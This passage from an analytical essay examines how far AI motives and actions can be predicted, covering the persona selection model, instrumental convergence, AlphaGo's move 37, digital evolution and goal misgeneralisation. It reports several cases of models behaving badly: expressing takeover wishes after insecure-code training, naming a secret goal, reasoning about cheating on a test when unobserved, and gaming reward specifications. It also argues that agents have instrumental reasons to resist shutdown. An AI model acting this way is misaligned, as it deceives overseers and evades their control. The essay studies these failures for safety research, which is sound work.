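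Designers who can use computers have a much quicker method: they can run a copy of the agent and watch it. If the copy receives the same inputs and the same random numbers, it will do what the original will do, and observing this takes little intelligence. A defender of the proof could answer that the designers and the copy together are as intelligent as the superintelligence, so nobody less intelligent has predicted anything. That is fair, but it limits the proof to people working without machines, which AI designers rarely do.

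Copies have practical drawbacks. The three Grok 4 runs in Szeider's experiment went different ways even at temperature zero, so designers may have difficulty reproducing a run exactly. A copy with access to a real bank account can also do damage while they watch it. And the agent might behave differently if it expects someone to be predicting it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) raises this problem for an AI that tries to predict the agents around it, since they may adapt to the prediction, but an AI can also adapt to people's predictions of it. If designers tell a contrary agent what they expect it to do, it can do something else, even if it isn't very intelligent.

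The proof's third line equates the ability to predict a decision with the ability to come up with it. In everyday life, people often have the first without the second. A nurse who has assisted at 500 routine operations may always know which instrument the surgeon will ask for next without being able to decide what the patient needs, because she has learned the sequence but not the reasons for it. When something unusual happens, she no longer knows what comes next. To predict the surgeon in every possible emergency, she would need something close to a surgeon's understanding, and Yampolskiy's definition requires this kind of prediction. So the step looks sound for unaided prediction across all situations, but unsound for prediction across a range of familiar ones.

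Matching another agent's ability may also not be enough to predict it exactly. Yudkowsky observes that to predict a chess opponent's every move, he would have to predict the opponent's mistakes too, which would be a problem of psychology rather than chess. For example, knowing that a brilliant player always panics when short of time would help a coach predict the player's moves, but she could not learn this from chess skill alone.

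*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* recasts the proof in terms of models of the world. A more intelligent agent has a better model of its environment. Predicting its actions requires capturing what is in that model, which a less intelligent predictor can't do because its own model is worse. The essay considers whether the predictor could make up for this by being faster or simpler, and argues that the more intelligent agent will usually have faced more pressure to be fast and simple too. This version doesn't depend on any definition of superintelligence, because the difficulty grows gradually. But a model that is worse overall need not be worse about everything. A dog, for example, has a much poorer model of the world than its owner but still knows when she is about to go for a walk.

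Yampolskiy also appeals to theorems about what programs can compute. Turing's result on the halting problem shows that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude that no method can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs meet a given standard of alignment. These theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but people can still find out what a particular program does. For example, Turing's machine for typing "0 = 1" will clearly never type anything else. A trained language model with fixed limits on the length of its input and output always stops, so trying every input would in principle reveal everything it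 would do. In practice there are too many inputs to try, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 inputs of just ten tokens. Melo and colleagues propose building only systems that are sure to halt. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this makes a single fixed system checkable in principle but possibly not in practice. He also offers a proof that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. This result also concerns a method that must work for all such systems, so designers might still be able to foresee how a particular one will change.

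### Options that nobody thought of

The observer in the chess example had five candidate moves in mind but did not know which one the player would pick. An agent might also do something nobody had thought of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has a term for this, *cognitive uncontainability*. Yampolskiy describes it as the idea that people do not and could not conceive of all the strategies open to an advanced system.

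An AI doesn't have to be smarter than its designers to do something they didn't anticipate. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than a person overall but searches possibilities that people have difficulty handling. Similarly, a two-year-old may find her mother's lost keys in the oven after her mother has checked every sensible place twice. The entry suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description. If so, the anecdotes are good evidence that designers overlook options, but they do little to show that the programs are more intelligent than the designers.

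In a simple enough setting, people can list every option. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. But this holds only if the players are limited to moves in the game. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a machine that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. Similarly, designers can list far fewer of an idle agent's options once it has a web browser and some money.

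In a stronger form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the agent's strategy as a good one even if they saw it beforehand. Arbital's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. She would understand running cold river water over the surfaces, but she wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because she wouldn't know the facts about gases and pressure that make it work.

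Yampolskiy reports two arguments for expecting AI to use strategies that people can't anticipate. The first is that some domains, such as human psychology, are rich and poorly understood, and people have often discovered surprising ways to exploit them. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the strategies of the twentieth, so we have little reason to think that our own picture of the world is the first complete one. But people understand some domains well enough to rule things out. No AI, however clever, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. Yampolskiy also quotes Michael Nielsen, who proposes using the laws of physics to exclude some futures even after machines have overtaken us.

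The air conditioner is far from beyond human conception. Arbital's example depends on nobody explaining the machine. A bright person from the eleventh century could presumably learn how it works with a few months of lessons. She would understand its purpose at once, since she wanted a cool house. Uncontainability in this sense is about methods, and an agent could use baffling methods to reach a goal that everyone understands.

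An AI might also adopt a goal that its designers could not have listed because it depends on facts they don't know. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, for example, could not have listed storing oxygen as a goal. But such a goal would be inconceivable to the designers only if no explanation could supply the missing facts.

### Three ways to predict an AI's motives

Bostrom thinks people can predict some things about a superintelligence even if they cannot understand much of its thinking. They can look at what its designers intended, at any human it was modelled on, and at what would be useful for almost any goal it might have.

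Designers can predict an AI's choices from their own intentions only if they can give it a stable goal, so this approach mostly fails for an AI that selects its own. It may still partly work, because the AI has to choose its goal by some standard. If the designers supplied that standard, they can ask which goals would meet it. In an earlier comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom makes a much bolder forecast of this type. He suggests that the world would probably settle into one of a fairly small number of possible futures, each containing as much as possible of something valued by the people who create the first superintelligence.

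The essay on increasingly intelligent AI argues that a more capable system carries any error in its goal further, so its designers have to predict the goal more accurately as the system improves. An error in the standard an AI uses to choose its goals could have the same effect. For example, parents who tell their child to "do something useful" with her life may expect her to become a nurse, but she may become an arms dealer and argue in detail that her work is useful.

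Bostrom's argument from useful means is the best known of the three. He argues that several instrumental goals are *convergent*, meaning they would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. An agent that wants something to happen in the future usually has a reason to stay in existence so that it can make it happen. It also has a reason to keep its present final goals, improve its own reasoning, develop better technology and acquire resources. An observer can therefore predict some of what the agent will pursue while knowing almost nothing about what it ultimately wants. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's contributors making a similar point about an imaginary alien machine. Someone who found superconducting cables inside it could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

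The argument assumes that the agent has a goal, can see what would help achieve it, and is in a situation where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Bostrom suggests that even an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips might acquire resources forever to keep checking that it had made 32, if this didn't conflict with anything else it cared about. But an agent with access to good advice, he notes, may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He also gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Yampolskiy goes further than Bostrom and claims that all instrumental goals reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible, which is hard to reconcile with the sea squirt example.

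If an AI selects its own final goals, much of this argument still applies, because money and computing power are useful whoever chose the goal. But at least one item on the list, preserving final goals, becomes doubtful, because an agent that is willing to reconsider its goals is not doing all it can to keep them. An agent that has not yet settled on a final goal may also have no reason to gather resources. A student who doesn't know what career she wants will still save money, because she already cares how her life goes, but an AI need not care in advance about the success of a goal it hasn't adopted. An AI might also choose a small goal, such as finishing a poem by midnight and then stopping, which would give it a reason to survive until midnight but very little reason to gather more resources.

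The argument's predictions are also fairly coarse. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence might acquire resources by methods that would not occur to us, perhaps using undiscovered physics. He predicts that a superintelligence with the necessary technology and no serious rivals would probably spread through space in a roughly spherical wave, but he does not predict how. Still, if Bostrom is right, an AI with a very strange final goal might spend most of its time on activities any human would recognise, such as staying alive, learning and gaining resources, and someone who watched only those activities could easily mistake it for an ambitious person.

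The remaining approach, prediction through inheritance, can help predict the final goals themselves. Bostrom applies it to an AI that engineers would create by copying a human brain into software in enough detail to reproduce how it works. The copy might share the person's motives and keep some of them after engineers had made it superintelligent. He advises caution because the copying or the later improvements could easily corrupt those motives.

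This approach assumes that the process that creates the AI passes on motives as well as abilities. If it does, the approach could work even for an AI that chooses its own final goals, since people also choose their goals using dispositions they did not choose. A copy of the woman who gave up politics for her family might well make the same choice, and her friends would be well placed to predict it. Language models are not copies of anyone's brain, so the approach applies to them only if learning to predict human writing also gives them human motives.

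## Whether learning from human text makes an AI humanlike

A language model that has only been pretrained will continue any text it is given. If the text is a story, continuing it well means keeping track of what the characters want. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the pretrained model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this required some model of what both characters believed and wanted. If so, a machine can learn human motives from human writing, at least well enough to portray them.

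### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can simulate *personas*, including real people, fictional people, and real and fictional AIs. On this account, post-training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which the model could already roughly play. A designer who wants to know what an idle assistant will do should then ask how the model would simulate a knowledgeable, well-meaning character who knows it is an AI and has no task.

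The best evidence for the account is that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior elsewhere. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write code with security holes in reply to simple requests. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. The only obvious connection is that someone who slips holes into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious. The account also explains why the model doesn't become malicious in general if the requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, since the same code then suggests nothing bad about whoever wrote it. In a similar experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

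Models also sometimes describe themselves as human. While running a vending-machine business, Claude told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* concedes that developers do, to some extent, train assistants to seem human. Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly, for example. But it's hard to see why anyone would train it to claim to wear a blazer, so that claim is better evidence than its warmth that learning from human text makes an AI humanlike.

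Researchers have also studied models' internal activity. A *persona vector* is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, and pushing the activity in that direction makes the model show more of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds such directions for four traits within the first 0.22% of pretraining for OLMo-3, an open model. Most of these directions could still steer the model after post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can detect emotional content from a model's internal activity equally well before and after post-training.

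These findings suggest that developers make the Assistant largely out of material from human writing. They are weaker evidence of how the finished system uses that material, since an honest accountant and an embezzler can have the same concept of fraud and still act differently. Marks and colleagues also admit that the parts a model reuses from pretraining may be the easiest for researchers to find, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

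Some human text is about AI. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. It is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and the model probably took it from there. The researchers had more or less asked for a secret goal, so this is poor evidence that Claude had one. But it shows how an AI could adopt a goal that no person would choose, yet that any reader of this literature could have guessed because people had already written about AIs pursuing it.

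The account is hard to test. Models have made mistakes that few educated people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare the model to a novelist whose character says that water boils at 50°C because the novelist believes it. The novelist means the character to be a sensible human but isn't able to write one. The comparison is reasonable, but it allows a defender of the account to explain almost any inhuman act as a humanlike intention badly carried out. Designers who accept the account can therefore predict an AI's goals more firmly than its exact acts, which they could still often get wrong.

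### An older argument from the builders' goals

People argued that AI would be humanlike before language models gave them much reason to. In 2015 the online magazine Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. The Swiss writer Rolf Dobelli answered that humans cannot construct "truly Alien Thinking", because whatever we create will reflect our goals and values. He thought alien thinking would have to evolve by itself, which he guessed would take roughly a million years. Kevin Kelly, another contributor, thought it almost certain that we would manufacture an alien intelligence within 200 years.

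Dobelli had in mind systems that work in narrow domains towards goals their creators specify, such as face recognition and balancing electrical grids. He expected people to understand such a system's solutions because they would understand either what it achieved or how it worked inside. Language models don't fit this description well because their developers don't specify what the network learns. A product can also reflect its maker's goals and still have effects the maker didn't want, as a steel factory produces smoke.

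Pretraining gives a better reason than Dobelli's to expect an AI to be humanlike. Its humanlike traits come from the text it learns from, so they don't depend on what its builders want, and they include many that the builders would rather leave out. Marks and colleagues expect that when AIs behave dangerously, the causes will be familiar ones, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. The persona account leads us to expect a machine that could have almost any motive people have written about, rather than one that shares its makers' purposes, as Dobelli's argument suggests.

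### What post-training does to the resemblance

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. For each model, they measured the average Shannon surprise of people's answers. In almost every comparison, the pretrained model predicted people's answers better than its post-trained version did.

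The differences were small. Training models to follow instructions worsened their predictions by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and training them to reason step by step did so by 0.14. Statisticians usually call even 0.2 a small effect. But in Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues tested only models whose weights are public, so the result may not hold for Claude or ChatGPT.

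A defender of the persona account can accept this result. A pretrained model can imitate a whole crowd of participants, but the Assistant is one careful, well-informed character, whose habits would be a poor guide to the crowd's. The gap was among the widest on reasoning tasks, where people often make mistakes and developers train models to answer correctly. So the Assistant might resemble an unusual person who rarely falls for trick questions. The result does rule out the simpler idea that anything trained on human text will keep behaving like an average human whatever the developer does to it afterwards.

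These experiments also gave people and models a task. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let them choose their own goals within a game. In each of 144 rounds, the player, an apprentice alchemist, picks one of six potions to attempt, guesses a sequence of two or four ingredients, and learns whether it worked. Nobody pays the players for learning recipes or tells them that a test is coming at the end.

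The 175 human players gradually explored the potions and differed a good deal from one another. Most of the five models either found one recipe and kept making it or did surprisingly badly. The models included Centaur, which its developers trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Asking models to reason step by step, or to play a student participant, helped only a little.

This is direct evidence that post-trained models can choose goals differently from people, though from a list of just six. A model may also have treated succeeding at a potion as its real task, which would make repeating a known recipe sensible. Although the models behaved differently from people, their behaviour was not hard to predict. Each model's 50 games were much alike, so someone who had watched a few could probably predict its next game better than a new human player's.

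### Why the resemblance might be shallow

A system could produce humanlike text by a process that is nothing like human thought, and it could predict human motives without sharing them. In the same way, a forger can paint a convincing Vermeer without seeing light as Vermeer did or caring about it, and may care only about money. Dorobantu (2024), in *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, points to image-recognition systems that usually label traffic signs as people would. But small changes to a picture of a stop sign can make such a system read it as a speed limit of 45, although any person would still see a stop sign. The system was recognizing signs differently from people even when it gave the same labels.

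People who apply this thought to language models sometimes picture the model as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the underlying model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously and describe an experiment that bears on it. They wrote a message in the user's voice that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task (a problem about dice) if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one (planning to poison a city's water) if it came up tails, then let the model finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the experiment, the post-trained model clearly favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model it came from was typically close to even.

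The Assistant wasn't speaking at that point in the text, so its character alone doesn't explain the result. The underlying model may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues think the experiment can't show which. Either way, the Assistant shows the same preferences, so a designer who knew it well could have guessed how the coin would land.

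Training can produce goal-directed behaviour with no human source. Programs have learned to play Go at a superhuman level from reward alone, without seeing a human game. Post-training also uses reward, and Marks and colleagues expect that more of it will create more opportunities for behaviour that no persona explains to emerge. They suggest this might happen if developers train AIs for jobs that no character in a book has had, such as directly running hundreds of factories in different places. They say they have not noticed the persona account becoming less useful so far, even though post-training grew substantially in 2025.

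General arguments that an AI would be alien often start from how many kinds of mind there could be. The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote in 1984 about a space of possible minds, and Yudkowsky has argued that human minds occupy a tiny part of it. This is a good reason not to assume every mind must be like ours. But like the orthogonality thesis, it concerns which minds could exist and gives little evidence about which one training will produce.

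Dorobantu gives more specific reasons by imagining a conscious AI and asking what its virtues would be. It might sense a person's heartbeat from disturbances in a Wi-Fi signal, remember everything, and think so fast that a human conversation seemed as slow to it as a garden growing. It would also lack the needs that evolution gave us. It might therefore be almost endlessly patient, but patience in a human means resisting the urge to hurry, and the AI would have no such urge. An observer might correctly predict that it would wait but misunderstand what waiting meant to it.

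Dorobantu's reasons concern bodies, senses and needs, and he says little about what a mind might absorb from text written by creatures that have them. Some of his guesses don't fit today's systems. He thinks a conscious AI might know itself completely, for example, but Szeider's Gemini agent couldn't predict its own next action. Most of the virtues are also easy to understand. Dorobantu notes that monotheists have long attributed most of them to God, so an AI that had them would be very unlike us, but in ways people imagined long before computers.

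### Drives that nobody can read off the training

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward. They support this partly by comparing training to biological evolution. The reward depends only on behaviour, and many different drives can produce the same behaviour in training. A developer therefore can't tell which drives the system has from what she rewarded.

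Suppose a developer rewards an assistant whenever a user thanks it. The assistant might end up wanting users to be better off, wanting to receive thanks, or wanting conversations to finish. In training, all three desires lead it to solve the user's problem quickly and politely. If the developer then gives it a free day with no users, it might look for people to help, write itself thank-you letters, or do nothing, depending on the desire. A hidden difference in drives would therefore be most likely to show in activity the assistant chooses for itself. Humans can conceive of all three drives, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real ones to be much messier.

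The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, published in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He finds it plausible that AIs will have alien motives but is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares. Models learn human concepts such as honesty very early, so those concepts can shape their motives. He also complains that pessimists count only the evidence that supports their side. Many people took the bizarre behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as a sign that AI is alien, but few of them reconsidered when later chatbots behaved normally. He also wrote that when models had misbehaved in tests, they had mostly done so for reasons people could understand, such as completing the task.

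In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith read aloud the private reasoning of an OpenAI model that was deciding whether to cheat on a test. The reasoning included repeated phrases such as "they parted illusions" and "disclaim marinade" between mostly normal sentences. He said it sounded a little like an alien mind that might betray you, but he was unsure what to make of it. The phrases might be a private shorthand, or they might do nothing. The rest of the passage is about whether anyone is watching, which is a very human concern.

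### Whether the designers need to understand the motive

Carlsmith's main reply is that an AI can be safe even if its motives are alien. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI will differ from the first somewhere, but it will cause a disaster only if the two concepts differ in a situation where lying would help it seize power, and it then lies. Similarly, we can trust two honest people with our house keys even if they disagree about whether some far-fetched case counts as a lie.

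How much a small error in an AI's values matters depends on the task. Carlsmith compares recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with producing the most catlike image possible. A system with a slightly wrong idea of a cat can do well at the first task and produce something grotesque at the second. He accepts that an AI that reshaped the world to maximise slightly wrong values could leave us with nothing we cared about. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power, and turning down such opportunities is more like the first task.

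If Carlsmith is right, designers need to predict only whether an AI will do certain things, such as resist being switched off, in situations where it could. They don't need to know what it ultimately wants or even what kind of activity it will choose. He concedes that alien motives make even this prediction harder, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than we are.

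His reply works less well for an AI that has no assigned task. When a user sets a task, the developer can tell roughly from the instructions which situations the AI will meet, and can test it in similar ones. An idle agent with a web browser decides what to read and whom to contact, so it partly chooses its own situations. The developer still has to predict what kind of activity it will choose in order to test it in the situations that matter.

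Even a humanlike AI might not stay easy to anticipate. People understand each other largely by using their own minds as a model. I know what you will do with a coffee cup because I know what I would do with one. If an AI reaches human ability by thinking as we do, we can understand it in this way, but it would also be fairly easy to improve. Its developers could give it more memory, or copy the best habit of thought from one such AI into ten thousand others overnight. It might soon be so far beyond us that our own minds are no longer a good model of it. If an AI reaches human ability by some other route, we can't understand it this way at all. We can only generalise from what it does, and our generalisations may fail when its circumstances change.

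This dilemma leaves out some possibilities. An AI might share our concepts and aims while working differently inside, as the persona account suggests. A pocket calculator does arithmetic in a way no person does, but anyone who can add can predict what it will display. Rules can also make behaviour predictable when the thinking behind it is not, as with a foreign driver who stops at red lights. But an idle agent has few rules to follow, so a designer who doesn't understand its thinking has less basis for predicting what it will do.

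### Telling a model that it is new

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the character the company wants Claude to have and describes Claude as a new kind of entity. Marks and colleagues call the constitution partly an attempt to create a new archetype for an AI assistant. They want Claude to have traits that are rare in fiction, such as uncertainty about its own nature, comfort with being turned off, and ease with working alongside many copies of itself. They recommend adding stories about AIs with these traits to the training data, because a model trained without good examples may imitate characters like HAL 9000 instead.

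If this works, Claude will be less like a human in those respects, and its designers will have anticipated the difference because they described it in advance. A Claude that calmly accepts being switched off would be new to someone who knew only people and films, but not to Anthropic, which wrote the constitution. The same holds for what Claude says about itself. If an idle Claude reflects on being an unprecedented kind of being, that is only weak evidence that it discovered this itself, since Anthropic had already told it so.

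The script can describe a model as unlike anything before it, though, without specifying what such a being does in its free time. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a forum post, notes that the first proper chatbot had no earlier examples of its own persona to learn from. According to the post, the base model had to work out what kind of person would act as its developers wanted, and it apparently settled on someone who talks in a customer-service voice. The model filled a new role with the nearest human one. A model that learns it is a new kind of being may similarly fall back on what people have written about new beings, from Adam to Frankenstein's creature.

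A human self-image fits a model badly, because a model can run as thousands of copies at once and may forget each conversation when it ends. An AI with time to reflect on this might replace parts of that self-image with something neither novelists nor Anthropic had suggested. A designer who tells the AI that it need not think of itself as human makes this a little more likely. If it happened, she would have predicted that the AI would change without predicting what it would become.

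### What would tell the two cases apart

A developer could test the persona account by changing the character and keeping the model the same. For example, they could write one system prompt for a monk and another for a bookkeeper, then leave both with nothing to do for a week. If the monk meditates and the bookkeeper tidies old accounts, the persona is probably directing the activity. If both take up the same pursuit, and it suits neither of them nor the Assistant, something in the underlying model is probably responsible. This comparison would be more informative than humanlike behaviour alone or a single bizarre act, neither of which can settle the dispute. Both sides expect humanlike behaviour in situations close to those in training, and a defender of the persona account can blame a bizarre act on poor acting.

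A developer could also change the training text. Tice and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, found in 2026 that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. A similar experiment could test how an AI chooses to spend free time. One model would be trained on thousands of stories in which idle AIs keep bees, and an otherwise identical model would be trained without them. If only the first model starts designing hives, its interest in beekeeping came from human writing.

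The developer could test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim by training models on the same text with different rewards. Suppose she rewards one model for passing automatic checks on its code and another for pleasing human readers. If the first model then spent its free time inventing checks and passing them, this would give the claim some support, but a keen student might do the same. The evidence would be stronger if the model spent its free time on something that no student, monk or fictional robot would have any reason to do, and that resembled the checks only in whatever feature had earned the reward.

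## Surprises from systems with a fixed goal

Many of the best-known surprises in AI come from systems whose designers gave them a goal, such as winning a game or moving quickly, and failed to foresee how they would achieve it. Most of these are surprises about how a system pursues a known goal, rather than about what it is pursuing. The difference matters because people often cite these cases as evidence that an AI left to itself would do things nobody could have imagined.

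### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, in four of five games. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth row from the edge. According to Envisioning's *move 37*, Go tradition strongly discouraged such a placement at that stage, and professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game.

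Google DeepMind explains that it first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games and then had it play against different versions of itself. AlphaGo could therefore estimate how likely a human was to play any given move. In a statement that History of Information reproduces, DeepMind put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, which is about 13.3 bits of Shannon surprise. For a spectator who knew nothing about Go and thought each of the roughly 325 empty points equally likely, the move would have carried only 8.3 bits. Knowing how people play made this move harder to expect, although it would have helped predict nearly all the others.

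AlphaGo played the move because its search considers how likely each move is to lead to a win, as well as how likely a human expert is to play it. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the estimated chance of winning must have been very high to outweigh such a low probability of human play. The search is partly random because the program samples the continuations it examines, so the same AlphaGo might have moved differently if the game had been replayed from that position. But chance alone is a poor explanation for a move the program rated so highly.

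Lee had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but he said the move changed his mind, adding, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." He may have been right, but AlphaGo's designers knew that it was trying to win by placing stones, and they could have listed every legal move in advance. They would have been wrong only about which move it would choose. In the fourth game, Lee won with a move of his own, the 78th, that DeepMind also rated at 1 in 10,000, and nobody concluded from it that his aims were beyond human understanding.

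### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

A move can be unexpected because it rests on an idea that no human has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) treat move 37 as an example in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They investigated whether AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, had concepts that humans lacked, and whether the best human players could learn them.

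The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because any difference between the versions was something the program had learned late. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had examined and rated lower. They then searched for candidate concepts, which were directions in AlphaZero's internal activity along which the chosen line scored higher than the others at every step. They looked for directions that used as few components of the activity as possible.

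Most candidates were useless because they were already familiar or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that mostly chose different moves from the finished program on positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for each remaining concept better than patterns in grandmasters' games did. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

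Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the last stage. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for these puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In one of the early puzzles, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn advance means White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, whereas without it White would be lost.

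The four grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, but by very different amounts. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. They described some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural".

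Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and a study of four players can't show much more than that. The grandmasters may have improved by learning to look for strange moves, without learning any particular concept. The researchers think players at this level are less susceptible to this effect because they look for unusual ideas all the time. A better check would have been to give other grandmasters the same amount of practice with AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions. The researchers made this comparison only when the student was a program.

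If the result holds, these concepts were new to some of the best chess players alive, but the players could grasp them well enough to start using them after a few examples. The researchers had more trouble putting the concepts into words and warn that their descriptions may miss part of them. Being able to use the concepts seems enough to count as understanding here, just as we would say that a child understands how to ride a bicycle long before she can explain it.

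The study can't show that humans could learn every concept AlphaZero uses, because the researchers searched only for concepts with a simple mathematical form and kept only those that one program could teach another. The two concepts on which the grandmasters did worse may have been too hard for humans, but with four puzzles each, chance is an equally good explanation.

AlphaZero also learned many human chess concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect them in its network, although the program had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded humanlike play. Presumably anyone who plays enough chess has to notice whether the king is safe. So two very different learners can independently develop similar ideas because they face the same problem.

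### Creatures that fell over and a robot on its elbows

In *digital evolution*, a program generates many candidate designs, scores them with a formula called a *fitness function*, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose programs surprised them.

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for clever limbs or a snake-like wriggle. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which is a fast way to cover ground for a short time. Some added a somersault. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

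Another story comes from Antoine Cully and colleagues, who in 2015 wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after being damaged. Their program searched a simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. One combination had all six feet touching the ground 0% of the time. The team assumed this was impossible, but the program found a gait that did it. When the researchers watched the video, they saw the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

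Both systems did what they were asked to do, but Sims's creatures showed that he had asked for something different from what he wanted, while Cully's robot succeeded in a case where the team thought it couldn't be done. In both cases the researchers understood the trick once they saw it. Readers may feel that they would have thought of it themselves, but Lehman and colleagues warn that people routinely overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome. The robot's elbow walk is the better evidence that designers can fail to anticipate what a system will do, because the team had a definite expectation that proved false.

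We can't tell from these stories how often such surprises happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes and picked the best of the 90 they received.

### When the reward is right and the learned goal is wrong

Sims's surprises could be blamed on his formula, but sometimes designers reward exactly what they want and the system still learns to pursue something else. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions.

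In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right of the level, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

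In training, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same actions, so the reward was the same for both. Going right was presumably easier to learn. An agent that goes right will still run into plenty of coins, which can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a crude program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and to the right, which got it in 55.50%.

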